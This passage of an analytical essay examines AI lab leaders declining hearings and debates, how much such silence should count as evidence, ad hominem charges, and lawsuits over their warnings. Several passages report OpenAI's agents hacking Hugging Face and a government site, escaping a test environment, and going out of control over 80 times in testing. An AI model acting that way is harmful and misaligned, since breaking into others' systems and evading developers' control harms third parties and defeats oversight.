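Eight days before the Canberra hearing, Altman and Amodei were in New York to address the United Nations Security Council. Dunya News' *OpenAI's Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council next week* (2026) had announced an open meeting, and The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* listed a third speaker, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked. Both lab leaders called for global cooperation, and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported warnings about humans losing control of AI systems.

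Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman told the council no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and that OpenAI would slow down. That is a stronger commitment than signing the 2023 extinction statement, and it raises the questions of how large Altman thinks the risk from OpenAI's next model is and, if it is above zero, why OpenAI should train it. The Security Council is a poor place to ask, since speakers read prepared remarks and governments then read theirs. Although the meeting was public and the stakes were high, it was closer to a keynote than to a hearing on the scale of public engagement.

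Legislators have had better chances to press Altman in private. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to visit Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner's spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Altman also met Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned of AI's "extraordinary dangers", to discuss a plan to give the public an ownership stake in AI companies (PBS's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*). So he does meet people who distrust the industry. A senator may ask better questions and get franker answers in private, especially about security, but nobody outside the room can check those answers later.

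Advocates also hold private meetings. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, with an hour from Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was scheduled to speak. A private meeting with only one side present deserves the same complaint whichever side it is. The advocates have less to answer for, since they aren't building the technology, but senators who heard only from them had nobody to point out weak arguments.

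### Hunger strikes, documentaries and debates

In September 2025, three protesters went on hunger strike to get answers from lab leaders. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and asked Amodei to meet him and to stop the race toward more powerful AI. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind and asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading labs agreed to do the same. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week on medical advice, Sheremet after 16 days, and Reichstadter after about a month. Google DeepMind gave reporters a general statement about the benefits of AI and the priority it puts on safety. Neither Amodei nor Hassabis answered the strikers publicly while the protests lasted.

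Four months later, at Davos, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. He said he thought so. This is close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had asked for, although an answer in an interview commits DeepMind to less than a formal pledge would. Hassabis either had a respectable answer during the hunger strike and did not give it to the strikers outside his office, or found one within a few months. He may have worried that a reply would encourage others to risk their health. Whatever the reason, his silence did not mean that he would never consider a pause.

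Filmmakers have had mixed success in getting interviews with lab leaders. For *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell interviewed Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, along with several people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. They also approached Musk and Zuckerberg, but neither gave an interview. The film presents both sides, but the filmmakers interviewed them separately, so no advocate could reply to a lab leader's answer. For *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025), Adam Bhala Lough spent months asking Altman for an interview without success, then commissioned an AI imitation of him to interview instead. Viewers learn very little about why Altman didn't take part.

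The nearest thing to the debate Pace wants took place in Toronto in June 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Tegmark over whether AI poses an existential threat. The audience voted before and after, a practice Pinker dislikes. LeCun was a senior figure facing two of the strongest critics available, but he didn't run Meta. He also thinks the danger is largely imaginary, so he never had to explain why someone who believes in the danger would build the technology anyway.

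Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim shared a stage with a critic, Dan Hendrycks, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026. Hendrycks, who according to the moderator had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He said that he used to favor narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. He also accused Anthropic, which had nobody on the panel, of having no safety plan. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, presents the main clash as one between Hendrycks and Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company rather than a frontier lab. Hodak argued that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state, a serious objection and close to one that Altman and his colleagues had made.

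### How much a refusal should change anyone's mind

A leader's refusal to face critics can be evidence that the leader has no good answer, as critics often suggest. The strength of that evidence depends on how often leaders who do have a good answer would also refuse.

Refusing an invitation can be weak evidence that a leader has no good answer. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a leader is equally likely to have a good answer or not. Suppose also that 90% of leaders without one would refuse, and that 70% of leaders with one would also refuse, because of lawyers, a full diary or dislike of the format. Among 200 leaders, 100 of each kind, 160 would refuse, and 90 of those 160, or 56%, would lack a good answer. A refusal would therefore raise the observer's estimate that the leader lacks a good answer only from 50% to 56%.

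If leaders with a good answer refused only 30% of the time, there would be 120 refusals, 90 of them from leaders without an answer, and the probability would rise to 75%. In general,

odds after the refusal = odds before × (refusal rate without a good answer ÷ refusal rate with one).

In the first case the odds rise by a factor of about 1.3, and in the second by a factor of 3. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates. But the formula shows that the useful evidence is about what a leader with a good answer would do. Almost everyone already assumes that a leader without an answer would refuse, so proof of that adds little.

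By the same arithmetic, an acceptance is more informative than a refusal when refusals are common. If 90% of leaders without an answer refuse and 70% of those with one do, then 10% of the first group accept, against 30% of the second. An observer who starts at a 50% probability that a leader lacks an answer should lower it to 25% after an acceptance, a much bigger change than a refusal would justify. This holds only if the event would expose a weak answer. Leaders of both kinds happily give keynotes, so agreeing to give one is not evidence that a leader has an answer.

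Repeated refusals add up, but less than they seem to, because they usually share a cause. Four refusals that were each worth a factor of 1.3 would together raise the probability to about 73% if they had separate causes. But a company whose lawyers have told the chief executive to avoid unscripted events will turn down the senator, the filmmaker and the protester for the same reason, so the later refusals add almost nothing to the first.

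Real refusals are easier to judge with the possible excuses next to the facts that weaken them.

| Refusal | Why a leader with a good answer might also refuse | What weakens the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei, Canberra, October 2026 | About a week's notice and a very long trip | Video was an option, and OpenAI did not ask for another date |
| OpenAI, the earlier Australian hearing | Large companies get many invitations | A polite no costs nothing |
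| Amodei and Hassabis, the hunger strikes | A reply might encourage others to risk their health | Either could have answered the question without meeting the strikers |
| Altman, *Deepfaking Sam Altman* | Far more interview requests than anyone could accept | Very little |
| Musk and Zuckerberg, *The AI Doc* | Busy, or wary of the filmmakers | Three direct competitors agreed to take part |

The last row is probably the most informative, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had jobs, lawyers and schedules similar to those of Musk and Zuckerberg. Even so, it may show only that Musk and Zuckerberg care less about seeming open, or think less of documentaries. The Canberra refusal is weak evidence on its own. If 95% of leaders without a good answer would have declined at such short notice, and 90% of those with one, the refusal raises the probability that the leader had no good answer from 50%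 to only 51%.

Anthropic's refusal is somewhat easier to excuse than OpenAI's because Anthropic complained of short notice and asked for another date. But asking is easy, and the request matters less than whether Anthropic appears. The Senate committee was due to report on November 16, which left more than six weeks. The committee could test whether short notice is the real reason by offering three dates and a video link. A refusal after that would be much harder to excuse.

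None of this weakens Hanson-Young's complaint about closed doors. When a leader doesn't appear, the public loses its chance to ask questions, whatever the leader's motive. Critics can show that leaders avoid scrutiny by counting invitations and appearances. They need the earlier arithmetic only to say what the leaders are hiding.

### When silence means the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 that seems to justify a much harsher view of silence. Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally common. Each seller knows the quality of their own goods and can prove it with a free certificate that nobody can fake. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

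If buyers assumed that a seller without a certificate had average goods, they would pay 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then show their certificates to get more. The remaining sellers would average 2, so the seller with a 3 would show a certificate too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and the seller with a 2 would do the same. Only the seller with a 1 has no reason to show a certificate, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller has the worst goods. Economists call this process unraveling.

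A critic could use this argument to conclude that lab leaders who stay silent have the worst answers, but only if disclosure is free. Even a small cost is enough to stop the unraveling partway. If showing the certificate costs one point, the sellers with a 4 and a 5 still show theirs. The seller with a 3 stays quiet, because paying would leave them with 2, the same as the average of the silent group. At a cost of two points, even the best seller gains nothing by showing the certificate, so everyone can stay silent and buyers learn nothing from silence.

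Appearing has several drawbacks of this kind for lab leaders. Information Age reported that when Kwon testified, the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare hack had broken the law. A lawyer would warn any executive in that position, innocent or guilty, to say little. Appearing also takes time, and two days in Canberra is a lot for someone running a company of that size. A bad format also puts off people with good answers. Pinker refused to debate Alexander and then answered him twice at length, so he plainly didn't refuse for lack of anything to say.

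The model also assumes that sellers can back their claims with proof that nobody can fake. A company can prove some things that way, such as the date of an email, but no document can prove that building advanced AI is wise. A leader with an excellent argument may reasonably expect critics to reject it, and a leader with a poor one may hope to persuade people by sounding confident, so the leaders with the best arguments don't reliably come forward first. Finally, the model assumes buyers know that the seller is choosing to be silent, but Altman may never have seen Lough's requests.

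Unraveling works better for narrow questions of fact that a company can easily answer. OpenAI could have told Australia in August that one of its agents had entered a government website. Kwon said the company waited because it wanted more facts first, which may be true, but the email would have taken almost no effort. Australian officials had good reason to draw a worse conclusion from a month of silence about a known intrusion than from a missed hearing.

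### How people read silence in the laboratory

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory with paid volunteers in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Revealing the number was free, so by Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning every sender with a number above 1 should have revealed it, and receivers should have guessed 1 when the sender stayed silent.

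Senders revealed high numbers and tended to hide low ones, including some that in theory they should have revealed. Hiding them worked because receivers understood that silence suggested a low number but still guessed too high. Senders' stated predictions of how receivers would react were accurate on average, so those who kept quiet were mostly making a sensible bet that receivers would guess too high. Receivers became more skeptical when the experimenters told them the true number after each round.

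People may therefore be too trusting when silence is voluntary and they seldom find out what it concealed. Someone who hears that a company declined to comment, but never learns the facts, is in much the same position. The experiment doesn't show that people are too trusting of lab leaders who skip hearings, because its senders didn't have to worry about lawyers, travel or a hostile audience. The receivers also had no prior opinion of the senders, whereas a safety advocate who already distrusts Altman could easily read too much into a missed hearing.

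Requiring people to disclose what they know doesn't solve the problem either. In *Complex Disclosure*, a later experiment by the same three researchers, senders had to report their number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report, for instance by presenting the number as a long sum. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and it worked because receivers made mistakes reading them. A chief executive legally required to testify could likewise give long, accurate answers that few listeners can follow. But a senator, or a critic like Marcus on the same panel, can ask for a simpler answer, which the receivers in the experiment could not do.

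## When a leader's motives matter, and when they do not

After several incidents during AI security tests, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks that use AI. *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, accused the signers of fighting to weaken or block safeguards at the same time. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used their leaders' warnings as evidence. The accusation and the lawsuit are consistent, because a warning can be true even if the person giving it is a hypocrite.

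Arguments about lab leaders often confuse three questions: whether a leader's claim is true, whether the leader believes it, and whether the leader is behaving acceptably. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2025 estimate that AI has about a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". Only evidence about AI can show whether 25% is too high. Evidence about Amodei, such as private remarks, would help show whether he believes it. Whether he is wrong to build the technology is a question of ethics and law, and he may be wrong even if he believes the estimate. The answers can come in almost any combination, so a leader could sincerely exaggerate the danger or repeat a true warning without believing it.

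### When attacking the speaker is a fallacy

Logicians call an attack on the person making an argument an *ad hominem*. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, by Hitchcock, summarizes the textbook account, in which the circumstantial kind traces someone's position to self-interest or dogmatic bias. Rejecting talk of extinction risk because it helps AI companies raise money would be an example.

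The philosopher Douglas Walton used the terms more narrowly. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) called an attack on someone's interests the "bias" type and preferred to keep "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency. Lab leaders face both, since some critics object that warnings of danger suit the companies too well, and others that the warnings are inconsistent with what the companies do.

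Whether either charge is a fallacy depends on what the critic concludes from it. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) discusses an example in which a parent tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies that the parent smokes. The child commits a fallacy by concluding that the case against smoking is worthless, since the parent may have excellent evidence that it causes lung disease. But the child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity. The parent can answer that nicotine is addictive, which explains the inconsistency and gives the child another reason never to start.

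Lab leaders similarly answer that they would like to slow down but can't while their rivals keep going. Their excuse is weaker than the parent's, because each lab also adds to the pressure on the others.

A charge of inconsistency also has to compare similar acts. Walton cites the 19th-century logician Augustus De Morgan's reply to a hunter who, when accused of cruelty, asks why his critic eats meat. De Morgan said the two cases would match only if the critic became a butcher for amusement. By the same reasoning, a safety advocate who uses a chatbot while calling for a ban on superintelligence isn't inconsistent, because the ban wouldn't apply to the chatbot.

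Some people are open to attack whatever they say. Krabbe and Walton imagine Wilma, a director of a coal company, who joins a discussion of acid rain. Her critics can call her biased if she plays the problem down, or ask why she works for a polluter if she calls it serious. Lab leaders are in the same position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* says that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". But a leader who stopped warning would seem to be protecting a product.

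Krabbe and Walton accept that Wilma's critics can bring up her job. Her interest is a good reason to ask her for more evidence, which she can provide, for instance by pointing to an independent investigation. The critics go wrong if they use her job to dismiss anything she could say. Someone who dismisses every possible statement by Altman or Amodei as self-serving makes the same mistake, and also gives them no reason to be honest.

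Yudkowsky and Soares make the advocates' version of this argument in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. They write that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real, and that people should study the technology instead of arguing about "the schemes of corporate executives". They concede that looking at the executives' motives helps a little in judging how far to trust them. By the same reasoning, a critic who pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had a book about extinction to sell would not have shown that the book was wrong.

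The arithmetic for refusals also applies to warnings, and it supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a leader would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. A warning then doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability to about 18%. If the leader would warn 80% of the time either way, because warnings attract investors, the listener should stay at 10%. A suspect motive can make a warning worthless, but it shouldn't push the listener's estimate below where it started. A warning would be evidence of safety only if leaders warned *more* often when there was no danger.

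### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Yudkowsky and Soares's advice works when the evidence is public, but often it isn't. Axios notes that the big labs work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else sees them, and have early training data on future models months ahead. If a leader says an unreleased model is dangerous, or safe enough to sell, most people have only the leader's word for it, so they have to judge the person.

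In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, credentials, interests and biases, and track record.

Goldman stresses that interests can distort an expert's opinion even when the expert is sincere. He cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to study drugs they expected to do well, but it could have arisen without anyone lying. So showing that a lab leader is sincere isn't enough to show that the leader is reliable.

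A leader's interests can also bias different claims in different directions. A leader seeking investment may gain by exaggerating how powerful the next model is, while one close to a release date may gain by playing down its faults, so an assurance that the model is safe deserves a lot of skepticism. An admission that it escaped from a test deserves much less, because few companies would invent that, though they might still describe the escape in a flattering way.

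Agreement among experts is worth less than it appears if they got their opinions from each other. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to the first opinion. In his notation, where *X* and *Y* are experts and *H* is the claim, *Y*'s agreement with *X* is extra evidence only if

P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

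In other words, *Y* must have some chance of noticing when *X* is wrong. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 extinction statement, but they and several leading advocates came from the same small circle and had read or heard many of the same arguments. Their agreement is still some evidence, because they have had years to test those arguments and strong reasons to find flaws in them, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. Goldman adds that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, a suspicion that applies to safety researchers as well as AI companies.

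He thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. In 2000, few people could have checked a prediction that there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check it by looking up. Claims about unreleased models can also be checked later, and much sooner. If a leader says in March that a model can find flaws in banking software, security firms can test it after its release in May. A journalist who kept a list of such claims would soon know whose to believe.

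Nobody can have a track record on human extinction, and a leader who reports test results honestly might still be a poor judge of catastrophic risks. To assess claims about those risks, listeners have to rely on arguments. Goldman suggests that even someone who can't follow the technical details can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. This is another reason to want lab leaders to face informed critics. But he warns that quick, fluent replies may only show that a speaker is well coached.

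The public often doesn't know a leader's motives. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, points out that lacking good grounds to trust an expert isn't always the same as having good grounds to distrust one. In that case, the sensible response to a claim the public can't check is to leave it open and ask for outside testing, rather than assume the leader is lying.

### Conduct that no rule governs

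Motives also help people predict what a leader will do when nothing else determines it, as is the case in much of AI development in the United States. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, writes that President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, while expressing openness to more guardrails, and that Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology.

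In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson later told Reuters OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. Unless a court steps in, OpenAI will decide when those safeguards are good enough. A leader who feared the next model would wait for convincing test results, while one who mainly feared losing customers to Anthropic would resume as soon as the company could defend the decision in public. Either could have made the same promise, and outsiders would see the difference only later, if at all.

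Knowing a leader's motives is still a limited guide to their later positions. Altman supported licensing for some models in 2023 and called government approval before release "disastrous" in 2025. Even if he was sincere in 2023, anyone who relied on his sincerity to predict his later position would have been wrong.

### Warnings as evidence in court

When people assign blame, they usually care about what someone knew. Running a red light is wrong even if the driver didn't see it, but it is worse if the driver saw it and kept going. Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 accuse AI companies of knowingly doing wrong.

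Public Citizen and the other nonprofits filed their suit on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, those practices include developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. No court had ruled as of November 13, when Bot Mutiny described the suit.

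In the complaint's opening pages, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. They also cite Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon" and Zuckerberg's acknowledgment that superintelligence raises concerns about whether humanity can keep control. They draw too on the registration statement Anthropic amended that week, a document companies file before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Earlier in the complaint, the plaintiffs write "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong" about the companies' warnings.

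The plaintiffs use the same quotations to prove both that the danger is real and that the companies knew about it. The quotations are weak evidence of the danger, for all the reasons a listener might discount a chief executive's warnings, and the plaintiffs sensibly add that independent experts agree. They are much better evidence of what the companies knew. Courts normally restrict the use of statements made outside the courtroom, but they make an exception for a party's own words when the other side wants to use them. Altman's remark is weaker evidence than some of the others because it sounds at least half like a joke and the plaintiffs took it from an article published nine years later. He also wrote his early essays on the danger before OpenAI existed. Anthropic's warning to investors is stronger evidence because it is recent, formal and made on the company's behalf.

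California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and order the company to change them and give up any profits from them. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped.

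This argument is more specific than the nonprofits'. A general warning that AI could end the world doesn't show that a company foresaw any particular accident, but a warning about AI-powered cyberattacks comes much closer to showing that it foresaw a later cyberattack by its own AI. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. The complaint may be fair, but it does little to show that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the problem.

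A company can't easily escape blame by claiming it never meant its warnings. If the warnings were sincere, it knew about the danger, and if they were marketing, it misled the public. Wilma faced the same kind of dilemma, except that a court can award penalties.

### Whether the lawsuits punish honesty

A lawyer who read both complaints would probably tell a chief executive to say less about catastrophe. The risk can be personal, since Altman is a defendant in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June. Talking about a slowdown is also risky. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. Plaintiffs have therefore sued some of the same companies both for continuing to develop AI and for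 promising to slow down.

But saying nothing wouldn't protect a company. Bonta's complaint depends on OpenAI's reassurances as much as on its warnings, because he alleges that the company misled people by promising strict controls it didn't have. Lawyers can also demand internal emails, and a company that discussed a danger privately while denying it in public would look far worse than one that had been open about it. Companies that sell shares to the public also have to disclose serious risks to investors. The suits will probably discourage offhand remarks in interviews more than formal disclosures. That would be a loss, because frank answers to unexpected questions are much of what critics want from live appearances.

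If a shop repairs a broken step after a customer falls, American courts generally don't let the customer use the repair to prove negligence, because that would give shops a reason to leave steps broken. Similarly, if courts treat a leader's warning about a risk as an offense in itself, leaders will learn to stop giving warnings. But never letting warnings be used to prove negligence would go too far, since a company could then protect itself by announcing every danger and fixing none. It would be better to ask what the company did after it gave the warning. A leader who spoke openly about a risk and then spent heavily to reduce it should be in a stronger position than one who knew as much and kept quiet.

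### The case for ignoring motives

Some people would say that focusing on leaders' character is a mistake. Airline passengers don't ask whether the chief executive cares about them, because inspectors check the planes and a crash would ruin the company. On this view, AI needs the same combination of binding rules and financial penalties, and debating Altman's sincerity takes time away from writing them. Motives are hard to discover and can change, and a board can replace a trustworthy leader overnight. Competition may also push a well-meaning leader to do what a greedy one would have done. OpenAI's pause lends this view some support. By its own account, the company stopped training its most capable models after Florida went to court, which didn't require a change in Altman's character.

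This is mostly right as advice about what to build, but rules leave decisions to the people who apply them. In 2025 Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring and signed a binding agreement that required, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The agreement was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Such a committee still has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and the company's leaders influence who sits on it and how much bad news reaches it.

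Enforcement depends on the company's cooperation too. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and then answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he says it refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. If so, investigators were still relying on the good faith of the company they were investigating. OpenAI disputes this account and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

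Good motives wouldn't have been enough either. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and even a company full of conscientious people can fail to monitor its own systems. Better monitoring would have helped regardless of anyone's reasons for building AI.

A leader's motives matter more when a rule leaves more to the leader's judgment. A rule telling a company to take reasonable precautions leaves nearly everything to the leader, while one that names a test, has outsiders run it and blocks any model that fails would leave very little. The leaders are also helping to write these rules, which worries people who fear regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain. But legislators can judge most of a proposal by reading it, whatever its author wanted. They need to trust the author only where the proposal rests on facts that the labs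 alone can see, such as what the next model can do, and they could reduce that need by sending in their own inspectors.

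## Are the leaders' warnings sincere?

People have explained lab leaders' warnings of catastrophe in four ways. The leaders may be advertising how powerful their products are, or seeking rules that burden their rivals, a form of regulatory capture. They may believe what they say, or they may believe something worse and soften it in public. More than one explanation can be true of the same leader. For example, a leader who sincerely fears AI may also notice that saying so attracts investors.

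### Who holds each explanation

The advertising explanation appeals to critics who think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees this talk as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that it encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes both among its examples of what it calls the Distraction Argument. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly said that unproven threats were a more comfortable subject for Silicon Valley than data centers, surveillance or war, in an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). She added that militaries already use AI systems to kill people.

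In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025).

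Sacks and the *Nature* editorial both distrust the warnings, but the editorial argued that they lead to too little regulation, while Sacks argued that they lead to too much. Both could be partly right if the warnings delayed some laws and hastened others. But a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to choose the strategy Sacks describes.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, argues that the warnings serve as advertising and give the companies an advantage over rivals even without a new law. A company that looks like the safest bet finds it easier to get money from investors and computing power from chipmakers and cloud companies, which leaves less for smaller competitors. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector", he said in *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a longer excerpt of the Associated Press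 report published by Hürriyet Daily News.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, has explained his American competitors' warnings in several ways. In April 2024 he called their interest in AI outsmarting humans "very religious", which suggests that they mean it (Hogg, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, 2024). By June 2026 he was accusing them of fear marketing meant to "solidify monopolies" (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026, in French). In September he told CNBC that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). On this last view, a company whose agents have just broken into someone's computers talks about the dangers of AI in general to avoid discussing how badly it ran the test.

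Mensch has interests of his own. Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026), which quotes CNBC at length, reports that Mistral had just raised 3 billion euros and had no plans to slow down. Mistral also provides its business customers with systems for monitoring AI agents, and Mensch recommended such systems in the same interview.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants to stop the AI race, thinks the leaders are mostly sincere. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that they are a few years from building something that scares them, and that they would like somebody to step in and defuse the race but don't believe anyone can. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he said they may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. He also thought many of them want to make "tons of money", and that some people in the industry would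 welcome AI replacing humanity.

Geoffrey Hinton thinks some executives say less than they believe. In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an episode of the podcast One Decision, he said that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly", and cited Hassabis as an example of someone who understood the risk and wanted to do something about it (Kumar, 2025, *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, has also said that executives soften their language.

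### What each explanation predicts

These explanations are useful only if they predict different things. The table compares their predictions, and the bottom row summarizes the evidence.

| Explanation | When the warnings began | What leaders say in private | What other technology executives say | Support for rules that bind their own company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | When there was something to sell or money to raise | Little fear | Similar warnings, since they sell similar products | Little, beyond vague or distant rules |
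| Regulatory capture | When the company was ahead and had rivals to hold back | Talk of competitors more than danger | Objections from companies that the rules would burden | Yes, if rivals would find the rules harder to meet |
| Belief | Before the company existed, or when new evidence appeared | The same fear as in public | Disagreement, as among researchers | Yes, including costly rules |
| Worse belief, softened | Early, then milder as the company had more to lose | More fear than in public | Silence or similar softening | Yes, but weaker rules than the private fear would justify |
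| Evidence | Musk and Altman warned before founding their labs, but Altman later grew more optimistic | Mostly secondhand, and it points in several directions | Most played down the danger in 2024, and they split over a slowdown in 2026 | OpenAI opposed a strict California bill in 2024, and Anthropic backed a lighter one in 2025 |

### When the warnings began

Krueger told the committee that worries about human extinction go back decades, well before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and that calling them a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false". The history supports him. Swoboda and colleagues trace one part of the argument to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965, when no AI company had a product to advertise, that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could set off a runaway increase. But the age of the worry doesn't show why a particular executive repeats it,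 since it may have become useful to the company.

Altman's 2015 essays are better evidence of whether he is sincere. He wrote them before OpenAI existed, so he had no company products to promote or rivals to hold back. A skeptic could reply that within months he was proposing a new lab to Musk, who could fund it. The essays may have helped persuade Musk, whether or not Altman wrote them for that purpose. But they also called for regulation, which would be an odd thing to include in a pitch for funding.

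Altman sounded less worried about extinction as OpenAI grew. The journalist Garrison Lovely traced the change in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a December 2024 survey in Obsolete of what technology executives have said about extinction. In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction statement, Altman told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he didn't mention extinction, and the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. Amodei also became more upbeat in public. Lovely considers him the most worried of the leaders apart from Musk, and thinks he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* partly to shed his reputation as a doomer.

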